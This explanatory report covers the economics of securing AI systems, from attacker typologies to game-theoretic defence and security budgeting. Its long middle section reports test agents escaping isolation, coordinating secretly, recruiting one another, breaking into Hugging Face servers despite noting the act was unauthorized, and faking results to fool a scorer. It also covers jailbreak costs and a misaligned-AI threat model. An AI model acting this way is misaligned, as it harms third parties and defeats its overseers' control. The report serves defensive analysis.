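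A company has little reason to count those losses when it decides how much to spend. If strict security costs it $1 billion a year in delayed products and cuts the risk of theft by 15 percentage points, the spending pays only if a theft would cost more than $6.7 billion. The company's own loss might be $2 billion and the public's $20 billion, in which case the spending would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. A company that adopts strict security alone also falls behind its domestic competitors. A common requirement would prevent this but wouldn't slow foreign laboratories, so it makes most sense to start with measures that take little research time, such as limits on outgoing data, and to reserve full isolation for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

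## AI agents as attackers: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself, running programs and using the results to choose its next step. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 chose their targets and left most of the work to Claude.

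### How a test turned into a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a specified flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It also tried to cut the models off from the internet.

In some tasks, nobody can exploit the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

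METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the non-profit's researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes how the agents communicated with one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages on an internal server from which all the agents downloaded software. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

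On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, the agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to start running commands on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

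In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and concluded instead that they had searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would reject a flag unless they had obtained it through the specified flaw. OpenAI still names looking up solutions as a main cause, and some agents did give that reason.

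Their assumption was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it days earlier. The break-in did not improve their scores.

METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says any important removal is disclosed in the report.

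### How the two companies found and stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through the language models it uses to find suspicious patterns in its security records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but the attack had already weakened. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, had ended early on 12 July for reasons METR doesn't know.

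When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible or which model the agents used. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents from one of its tests that were attacking its own network. It found credentials stolen from Hugging Face among their files, and on 20 July it learned that they were responsible for the breach. OpenAI stopped the test and began rebuilding the affected systems, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

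OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test whose agents were exploring the internal network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server they used for messages. It repaired the server and restarted the tests two days later. The people in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it in May and could have told them with very little effort.

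### The agents and the four quantities

An agent earns no wage, but helping the others could reduce its chance of passing its own task, and the agents took this into account in their messages. Some acted as recruiters and looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing allowance. They asked these agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something. One recruiter argued that an agent which had already seen the flag had no score left to lose, so it would give up nothing by helping.

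OpenAI paid for the computing. The agents had no money to buy exploits or accounts, so they had to find or make everything that OpenAI hadn't given them.

The agents started with access to an internal software server. They found several zero-days, which can cost up to $2.5 million each, and ran the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. A criminal gang would normally have needed money or years of work to acquire the same infrastructure.

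Rationality is harder to judge. The agents' choices mostly made sense if the scorer worked as they assumed, and they had trouble testing that assumption because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. But they also interfered with each other. One complained that another was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and ignoring requests to pause. METR can't say how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

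The prospect of punishment seems to have had little effect. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. The police can't arrest an agent, so any legal penalty would fall on OpenAI. The agents sometimes recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and continued. At least one other refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board hours before the attack quickly joined the attack.

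The cash cost, the value of an hour and the expected penalty in the condition for attacking were therefore all close to zero. Even a tiny chance of a better score was enough to justify an attack, so OpenAI could not have deterred the agents by making attacks slower or more expensive. It could have removed their reason to attack by giving partial credit for reporting that a task was impossible. If a solved task earned one point and such a report earned 0.2, an agent with a 10% chance of solving the task would do better to report it and stop. But OpenAI would then no longer see the rare successes on very hard tasks, which are part of what the test is for.

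### A misaligned AI beside states, insiders and terrorists

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, had already put AI systems on a list of attackers. Their subject is secret tampering with models, such as training one to insert flaws into the software it writes for a particular government. They name four likely culprits:

| Attacker | Motive | Main limit | Consequences if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
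| State | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Few limits on budget | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Own access and expertise | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged during training | The environment it runs in | Retraining, modification or decommissioning |
| Terrorist group | Political aims, military advantage | Money and expertise | Military retaliation, prosecution |

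Criminals are missing because Banerjee and Aarne think they would earn more from ransomware or stolen weights than from tampering.

They had in mind a model that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals, and they thought models at the time probably weren't capable of it. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, and METR found that they rarely tried to deceive people. But they did work on falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked results, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell. A developer investigating such an incident can't safely rely on any record the agents were able to edit.

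Banerjee and Aarne expect a misaligned AI to get in as an insider would, through direct access to the developer's systems. This fits OpenAI's agents, which began inside its network, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face. RAND assumes that insiders are far less skilled than a professional gang, but these agents were not.

OpenAI did impose the penalty in the table when it shut the research model down. This probably won't deter other agents, because an agent whose run ends in a few hours loses very little by being shut down, whereas a human employee who gets caught might lose decades of income.

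### When tailored attacks pay

Human attackers can also use agents. OpenAI expects them to build groups of agents deliberately and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. Whether criminals build such groups depends on what the agents cost.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argued that language models let criminals study every victim closely. Previously, criminals had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying one rich victim. In one experiment, a model given the emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use that, but analysing all the emails with a model good enough to notice the affair would have cost several thousand dollars.

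Suppose the cost was $3,000, or $20 per employee. If one employee in 150 has such a secret and would pay $500 to keep it hidden, the blackmailer can expect to collect only $3.33 per employee and would lose money. At a tenth of the cost, or $2 per employee, the scheme would be profitable.

The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The model cost $270, which the researchers judged too much for extensions with so few users. They also had to check the 54 reports by hand. At half an hour per report and $40 an hour, this would cost a criminal $1,080, four times as much as the model.

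The strongest models have not become cheaper per token since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, a more powerful model released in 2026, costs $5. But agents can now do more of the work, such as testing their own exploits, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. The table assumes that an agent takes an hour to check each report, at $9 an hour with Opus 4.6, and that the search finds the same three serious flaws.

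| | 2025, human checks | Opus 4.6, agent checks | Model at a tenth of Opus 4.6's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 200 extensions | $270 | $450 | $45 |
| Checking 54 reports | $1,080 | $486 | $49 |
| Cost per serious flaw | $450 | $312 | $31 |
| Gain needed from each of 1,000 users | 45 cents | 31 cents | 3 cents |

Attackers with the best model save less than a third. They would save more by waiting until a cheap model can do the same work. GPT-4o mini, for example, was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the Enron emails and cost less than a hundredth as much. Even about 3 cents per user may be too much for some attacks. If only one user in 1,000 yields any money, the attacker needs $31 from that person to break even.

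Some tailored attacks were cheap even in 2025. In another experiment, a model operated a bank's website from inside a customer's logged-in browser and filled in a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. The attack would be profitable if more than one attempt in 167 succeeded. Even with cheaper models, the attacker would still have to get into the browser first, and the real bank would still ask the customer to confirm a transfer to a new recipient separately.

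### What $10,000 buys

RAND defines an OC2 attacker as a lone specialist working for several weeks with a budget of up to $10,000. An agent's hourly cost depends mainly on the model's price and how many steps the agent takes per hour. The table uses the earlier estimate of 15 cents per step for a long programming task with Opus 4.6.

| Model | Steps per hour | Cost per agent hour | Hours for $10,000 |
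|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 180 | $27 | 370 |
| Opus 4.6 | 60 | $9 | 1,111 |
| A tenth of the price | 180 | $2.70 | 3,704 |
| A tenth of the price | 60 | $0.90 | 11,111 |

A person working alone for four weeks puts in 160 hours, while an OC3 gang of ten working for four months puts in about 6,400. If the lone attacker spends $10,000 on the best model, it buys two to seven times as many hours of work as they put in themselves, which is still much less than the gang's labour. With a model at a tenth of the price, the same sum could buy more than the gang's labour.

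If the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for an average of 12 hours each, their 8,400 hours would cost about $76,000 at $9 an hour. That is far above OC2's budget and well within OC3's $1 million. The true cost was probably higher, because OpenAI says the agents that drove the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning.

Someone also has to supervise the agents. In the example from GTG-1002, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. At ten minutes per agent hour, 1,111 agent hours would need 185 hours of review, or more than four weeks of full-time work, and 11,111 agent hours would need most of a year. OpenAI's agents coordinated without a supervisor but spent days on a goal that turned out to be pointless, and an attacker who leaves agents unsupervised takes the same risk.

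### Why the lone attacker still falls short of OC3

Money spent on agents doesn't buy everything an OC3 attacker may have. The attacker may already control hijacked computers and know people who can move stolen money, or may be an insider with access to the weights. Agents can build some of the technical infrastructure, as OpenAI's did, but they can't easily bribe an employee or collect cash.

Agents also make mistakes. If an attack takes 30 steps and an agent completes each one 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 21% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 91%. *LLMs unlock* makes a similar point about mass attacks, in which an attacker who fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. But failures can alert the defender. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack, the attacker's chance of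 ever succeeding is only 58%, even with unlimited attempts. If each failure has a 50% chance of triggering the alarm, it drops to 35%. Against attackers with cheap labour, a defender may therefore gain more from detecting failed attempts than from making each attempt more expensive.

Providers can also watch for attacks. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but this claim hasn't been tested against an outside attacker. By FAR.AI's estimates, finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than the OC2 attacker's whole budget, while finding one for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 would cost about $200. The attacker could also rent computers to run an open-weight model, though the results might be worse.

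Defenders can use AI agents too. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A smaller firm might not have such a model ready, and the analysis can be expensive. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of free computing to study the incident, forty times the budget of an OC2 attack.

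A lone attacker with $10,000 worth of agents therefore comes closest to OC3 when attacking companies with exposed credentials, unpatched software and nobody monitoring their systems at the weekend. Hugging Face was better defended than that and still lost control of some of its servers on a Saturday. It has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

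## Choosing defences by attacker

Hugging Face's faster alerts would help against almost any intruder, but most defences work against only some attackers. Making an attack use more of a resource deters only attackers who are short of that resource. For example, a ten-dollar charge can stop a teenager, but an intelligence service may hardly notice even ten million dollars.

### Which defence works on whom

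| Attacker | Raise the cash cost | Raise the hours | Lower the value of success | Raise the risk of getting caught | Close routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script user | Works: has little money | Weak: has free evenings | Weak: wants the result for personal use | Warnings seem to work better than court cases | Works: depends on published methods |
| Researcher | Weak: can afford a little more | Works: time is expensive | Better to raise the value of reporting | Backfires: scares off people who report flaws | Works briefly: soon finds a variant |
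| Criminal organisation | Works if the cost recurs with each key or account | Works if another crime pays as well | Works: needs buyers | Seizures hurt, prison is often out of reach | Often moves the crime to another victim |
| Commercial rival | Works if caps, identity checks and quick bans combine | Weak: has staff to spare | Works: poorer answers are worth less for training | Sanctions might work | Hard: the route is the product |
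| Insider | No effect: already has access | Weak: can copy slowly | Works: compartments limit the haul | Works if someone is likely to notice | Partly works: staff need some access |
| State group | Almost no effect | Buys time for detection | Weak: wants the contents | Detection can cost it an exploit, punishment rarely matters | Works once nearly every route is closed |
| AI agents acting without orders | No effect: the developer pays | No effect: they earn no wage | Works: credit for reporting an impossible task | Shutting them down works, threats don't | Works if the isolation holds |

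Several of these ratings are based on very little evidence. The row for AI agents comes from the Hugging Face breach alone, and the row for insiders relies heavily on the Linwei Ding case.

Detection ends an attack whether the attacker is a teenager or a spy, but punishment works only on people whom a court or a government can reach. A company should therefore pay for detection even if it can't threaten attackers with punishment.

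### Why half-measures fail against states

Suppose a hobbyist has two independent routes into a system, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%, and closing one route cuts that chance to 10%. Now suppose a state has eight routes, each with a 50% chance.

| Routes closed | Hobbyist's chance of success | State's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 99.6% |
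| 1 | 10% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 98.4% |
| 4 | | 93.8% |
| 6 | | 75% |
| 7 | | 50% |
| 8 | | 0% |

Closing one route almost halves the hobbyist's chance of success, but closing four hardly changes the state's. If 100 hobbyists attack each year and each success costs the company $20,000, closing one of their routes saves $180,000 a year. Suppose the state has a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, and a successful attack would do $10 million of damage. Closing four of its eight routes saves only about $29,000 a year, but closing the last one after the other seven saves $250,000 a year.

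A company that stops halfway through building defences against state attackers may therefore have spent most of the money for little of the benefit. This supports RAND's advice to finish one security level before investing in the next.

Real attack routes are rarely independent, and this can help the defender. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) maps the steps an attacker can take through a system. If the system contains only one prize, the best defence spends the whole budget on the steps that are cheapest to defend and that every path to the prize must cross. Anyone who steals model weights over the network has to send them out, so a hardware limit on outgoing data slows all such thieves, however they got in, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

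Alarms limit AI agents that keep retrying, and they can also lower an attacker's chance of success more than closing routes does. If the state tries its eight routes in turn and each failure has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the operation, its chance of success falls from 99.6% to 67%. That is lower than with six routes closed and no alarm.

### When the attacker can watch the defender

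Attackers respond to the defences they see. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower observes it before choosing. In the security version, the defender has too few guards for all the targets and decides how often to protect each one. The attacker can learn these frequencies but not where the guards will be on a particular day. Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on this model, called ARMOR.

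De Nittis and Trovò (2016), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, give the attacker's expected payoff from a target as:

U = x × P + (1 − x) × R

Here x is the chance that the target is guarded, P is the attacker's (negative) payoff if it is, and R is the reward if it isn't. A perfectly rational attacker chooses the target with the highest U.

Suppose a company has one team to watch two servers. An attacker who breaks into server A while nobody is watching gains $3 million, and the company loses the same amount. Breaking into server B unwatched gains the attacker $1 million, which the company also loses. An attacker who targets the server the team is watching loses $1 million, and the company loses nothing. If the team watches A two-thirds of the time and B the rest, the attacker's expected gain is about $333,000 from either server.

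The attacker is then indifferent between A and B, but the company expects to lose $1 million if the attacker chooses A and $667,000 if the attacker chooses B. The standard solution assumes the attacker chooses B, because the company could make B the better target by watching A slightly more often. But this works only on an attacker who notices tiny differences and always acts on them.

| Time spent watching A | Loss if the attacker chooses A | Loss if the attacker chooses B | Loss if the attacker tosses a coin |
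|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | $1 million | $667,000 | $833,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |

Watching A three-quarters of the time costs the company $83,000 more against a perfect attacker. It saves the same amount against one who tosses a coin, and $250,000 against one who attacks A. A company that knows little about its attackers may prefer the second plan, because its expected loss is the same whichever target they attack.

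Some attackers can't observe the defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the defender's best plan against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at the same time. The defender can therefore use that plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

### Attackers who often choose the better target

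Quantal response is a model of people who usually, but not always, choose well. The probability of choosing a target is:

probability = e^(λU) ÷ the sum of e^(λU) over all targets

The number λ is called precision. When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ increases, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. If two targets have payoffs of 2 and 1, the attacker chooses the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1, and 56% of the time when λ is 0.25. The attacker chooses the worse target less often when the difference in payoffs is larger. With λ at 1 and payoffs of 6 and 1, this happens less than 1% of the time.

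Precision (λ) depends on the payoff units, so a value measured in a game scored in points can't simply be applied to dollars. It also doesn't explain why an attacker chooses badly. A script user with a broken tool and a state operator with an impatient minister could have the same λ, but better information would help only the script user.

Defenders make mistakes too. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies the model to a defender's investments and finds that a more error-prone defender chooses the best investment less often and loses more.

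### What happened in experiments and in the field

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had 547 people play 11,102 games for *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. In the main version, based on the Los Angeles airport, the player attacked one of eight terminals protected by three guards. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each terminal. Most were online workers paid a dollar plus a bonus for doing well.

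Ordinary quantal response predicted the choices poorly. It fitted the data in only 8% of 100 sets of payoffs. The researchers then replaced the expected payoff with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

This version fitted 51%. It suggests that players reacted strongly to the guards rather than multiplying probabilities by payoffs. Raising the chance of a guard at a terminal by ten percentage points reduced the odds of an attack there, relative to any other terminal, by about 63%. The defender would have had to make the penalty 6.6 points harsher to get the same effect, on a scale where the worst penalty was 10. This resembles the booter market, where court cases had no consistent effect.

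A defence based on the new score did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost to it in one. MATCH is a method that limits the defender's losses when the attacker deviates from the best choice. When the researchers gave MATCH the same score and tuned it, the other defence's lead narrowed to five wins and three losses. They had picked the 22 sets partly because the methods recommended different defences, so the choice of method would matter less in a typical case.

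Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These players were more rational than the online workers, but the defence based on the score still beat one that assumed perfect rationality. They were playing a game, though, whereas a real agency would have months to study a target.

De Nittis and Trovò report that in later experiments, fitting the same score to new data made players look attracted to guards. In fact, players avoided heavily guarded targets but paid too little attention to low and moderate chances of meeting a guard. Players who had succeeded against one kind of target also tended to choose a similar one in the next round. After a break-in, a company should therefore first check systems similar to the one that was breached.

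In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on computer networks protected by decoys. They compared a defence designed for a quantal-response attacker with one designed for a perfect attacker. The quantal defence did better in all 144 comparisons, which varied the attacker's true precision and the defender's estimate of it. In the network they describe most fully, its largest advantage was 0.49 points, when the defender was losing about 77. The gains of 46% to 175% in their abstract come from separate runs that rescaled the payoffs each time.

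On that network, the two defences put decoys on the same five machines in slightly different proportions. The advantage came from ties, as in the example with two servers. Rahman and colleagues also tested a single quantal defence against 18 attackers, some of whom followed quantal response while others chose differently. It won against 12, roughly tied with two and narrowly lost to four, who usually or always took the single best option. On a smaller network, the quantal attacker who did the most damage was moderately confused, probably because they still prefer valuable targets but are hard to steer.

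Field evidence is scarcer. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes TRUSTS, which schedules patrols on public transport. Its schedules against fare dodgers did significantly better than random ones, even though officers used their knowledge of the situation that day to improve the random schedules. This supports planning patrols with game theory, but it doesn't show which assumption about rationality is best. The designers of earlier counter-terrorism systems couldn't run such an experiment because they had no real terrorists to test against.

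Wildlife rangers have more data because poachers attack often. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) models poachers' habits from past records instead of assuming they are rational, and reports that allowing for uncertainty in its predictions increased snare detection by an average of 30%. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studied two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. It estimates that a large increase in patrols (one standard deviation) reduced the odds of finding poaching in the same square kilometre the next year by about 26%, and that a similar increase in the illegal activity rangers found, mostly snares, reduced those odds by about 40%.

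Xu and colleagues think the difference arises because poachers notice a missing snare but rarely see a ranger. In one park, rangers saw poachers in person in only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations. They also found more poaching next to areas where rangers had found it before, and concluded that poachers had moved. But poaching may instead have become more common throughout the wider area.

AI companies have to decide what to let attackers see. A user will notice a closed account, which may discourage a casual one. But visible refusals can help a persistent attacker. FAR.AI's "smart" attacker, for example, saved money by seeing quickly which jailbreaks failed.

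The evidence for game theory is weaker in network defence than in patrols. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, notes that researchers had tested theoretically optimal systems for responding to intrusions only through analysis or simulation. His own tests use a more realistic virtual copy of a company's network, but the attackers are still programs rather than people.

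### How much to spend

A well-known rule is that a company should spend no more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on security. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach (Ebel and Mitra, 2022, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*). If that chance is 50% and a breach would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the limit is about $370,000.

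The simplest case shows where the 37% comes from. If every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and the first dollar reduces the expected loss by k dollars, the best amount to spend is ln(k) ÷ k of the expected loss. This share is 27% when k is 1.5 and 23% when k is 10, and it peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when k is e, or about 2.7. A company should spend less if security hardly works, and also if it works so well that a little is enough. Because 37% is a ceiling, a company that treats it as a target will usually overspend.

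Other mathematicians later proved that the rule holds more widely, as long as each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Defending against the state with eight routes breaks this condition. Suppose the state is certain to attack, a break-in would cost $10 million, and closing each route costs $1 million. If the company does nothing, it loses $9.96 million on average. If it closes four routes, its spending and remaining expected loss total $13.4 million, and if it closes seven, they total $12 million. Closing all eight costs $8 million and leaves no expected loss, so the best plan spends 80% of what the company would expect to lose by doing nothing.

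The rule also ignores how attackers respond to defences. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker decides how many times to try and gives up if each try is too unlikely to succeed. In one of their examples, with amounts read in millions of dollars, a successful attack gains the attacker $10 million and loses the defender the same amount. Each try costs the attacker $1 million and initially has a 75% chance of success. The rule's original model would recommend spending $1.7 million on defence, which cuts that chance to 27%, but the attacker would then try three or four times and succeed 69% of the time. Spending $6.9 million cuts the chance to 9.5% per try, which is too low to justify the attacker's cost. This plan has the lowest total cost to the defender, counting both spending and expected losses.

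If each attempt cost the attacker only $10,000, the company would have to spend about $750 million to cut the attacker's success rate to 0.1%, the level needed for deterrence. It would do better to accept the loss. Small changes in the attacker's costs can therefore shift the company's best budget from a large sum to almost nothing.

### Why averages fail for rare attacks

Expected loss is useful when attacks happen often enough to estimate their rate. A company that loses 200 keys a year can estimate next year's loss fairly well. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost $5 billion, and experts put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The expected loss is then between $5 million and $250 million a year, and Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending is between $1.8 million and $92 million. Past cases can't narrow the range much because victims never disclose most well-resourced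 state attacks.

The probability also depends on what other companies do. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) contrast accidents, such as a faulty update, with attacks whose timing and target someone chooses. Their model shows why software that many firms share attracts attackers. If an exploit costs $1 million to develop and each firm yields $50,000, attacking 19 firms loses money, but if two more firms buy the same AI model, the attack becomes profitable and all 21 can become targets.

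Averaging also gives no extra weight to a loss that would end the company. Suppose one measure would save $15 million a year in routine fraud, and another would cut the yearly chance of a fatal $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The second saves only $5 million a year on average, but a company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably choose it.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that only prevention can reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, because monitoring comes too late. This follows from their assumption that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. The assumption fits a training method that a spy can read in ten minutes, but less so model weights if a limit on outgoing data makes the theft take 23 days. Their numbers are illustrative, so a company can't use their model to decide how much prevention to buy.

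A company can avoid some of these problems by deciding which grade of attacker it must withstand and then looking for the cheapest complete set of defences against that grade. RAND's security levels work this way. The company can't use them to judge whether the protection is worth its price, but it can't judge that from an expected loss that could be off by a factor of fifty either.

### Defences that only add cost

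Some defences make everyone do extra work instead of trying to identify attackers. In *Security Without Detection*, Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025) designed one for small internet-connected devices. It makes each visitor's computer solve a puzzle, imposes longer waits after failures, mixes decoys with real resources and pads the data it sends. They claim that attackers use between 85 and 520 times as many resources as the defender.

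The paper's main example has 10,000 attempts, which decoys increase to 13,000. Each attempt involves solving a puzzle and waiting eight seconds, and the attacker's time is valued at $50 an hour. The arithmetic contains two errors, each by a factor of ten.

| Attacker's cost | As published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Solving puzzles | $3.20 | $0.32 |
| Waiting | $144 | $1,444 |
| Total | $147 | $1,445 |

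The corrected total looks even better for the defender, but nearly all of it is the cost assigned to the attacker's waiting time. A program does the waiting, so its owner can sleep or attack other devices. If waiting costs nothing, the attacker pays 32 cents. Singh and colleagues put the defender's cost at half a cent in this calculation and 82 cents in their test of password guessing, so the attacker pays 64 times as much as the defender by the first figure and less than half as much by the second.

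In that test, 62% of attacks still succeeded. The defence made a simple attacker 32 times slower, but one who adapted to it only 4.2 times slower. The four attackers in the study have budgets from $50 to $10,000. Singh and colleagues say the defence won't deter states, because they can spread the puzzles over many hijacked computers. The defence also doesn't stop insiders or attacks that need only one attempt.

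So the claimed ratio of hundreds to one is not a valid measure of deterrence, even against criminals. The delay is more useful because it gives defenders time to notice the attack. The 13,000 waits add up to 29 hours, so if someone notices after five hours, the attacker has made only about a sixth of the attempts.

Puzzles of this kind would do almost nothing to protect a chatbot on their own. They would add a total of 32 cents to the cost of thousands of requests, while someone looking for a Grok jailbreak already expects to pay $58.

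### When the profile is wrong

A company that chooses defences by attacker has to guess who will attack, and it may guess wrong. Script users copy researchers' jailbreaks, the same resellers serve several AI companies, and anyone can download the tool that officials linked to suspected Chinese intrusions. If a company prepares for a gang with ordinary tools, and a state then sells or leaks a good exploit, the gang may be able to use routes the company left open.

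This objection is stronger against labelling attackers than against estimating their costs. A company can work out that a $200 cap makes a stolen key worth less without knowing who the intruder is. If the price of an exploit falls from $500,000 to $5,000, the company should assume that gangs can now afford it and update its plans. But motives are harder to infer from prices, and a defence that lowers resale value is wasted if the thief is a spy.

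Barth and colleagues describe a strategy that needs much less information, in which the defender knows nothing about the attackers' motives and doesn't assume they are rational. After each attack, the defender moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used, favouring those that are cheaper to defend. Suppose a company divides its budget equally among three known routes and multiplies a route's weight by 1.5 after each attack on it. After one attack, that route gets 43% of the budget, and after two it gets 53%.

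Barth and colleagues judge a defence by the attacker's return, the attacks' yield divided by their cost. They prove that, over enough rounds, the learning defender keeps this return almost as low as the best fixed plan could, even if the planner knew every weakness in advance. The learner can also avoid spending money on defences against attacks that never come.

The proof holds only if the company can move its budget freely and no single attack is catastrophic. Stolen keys, fake accounts and most jailbreaks roughly meet these conditions, so a company can let recent attacks guide its spending on defences against them and worry less about who is responsible. It can't wait for its weights to be stolen before learning how to protect them, because a single theft could be catastrophic. It also learns nothing from attacks it fails to notice, which are more likely to come from states.

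A patient attacker could exploit a company that relied entirely on learning. It could launch cheap, noisy attacks on customer accounts, wait for the company to move its security staff there, and then go after the model weights. The attacker's average return over the whole campaign might still satisfy the theorem, but the company would have lost its most valuable asset. The company should therefore set aside a fixed budget for protecting the weights and not cut it in response to recent attacks elsewhere.
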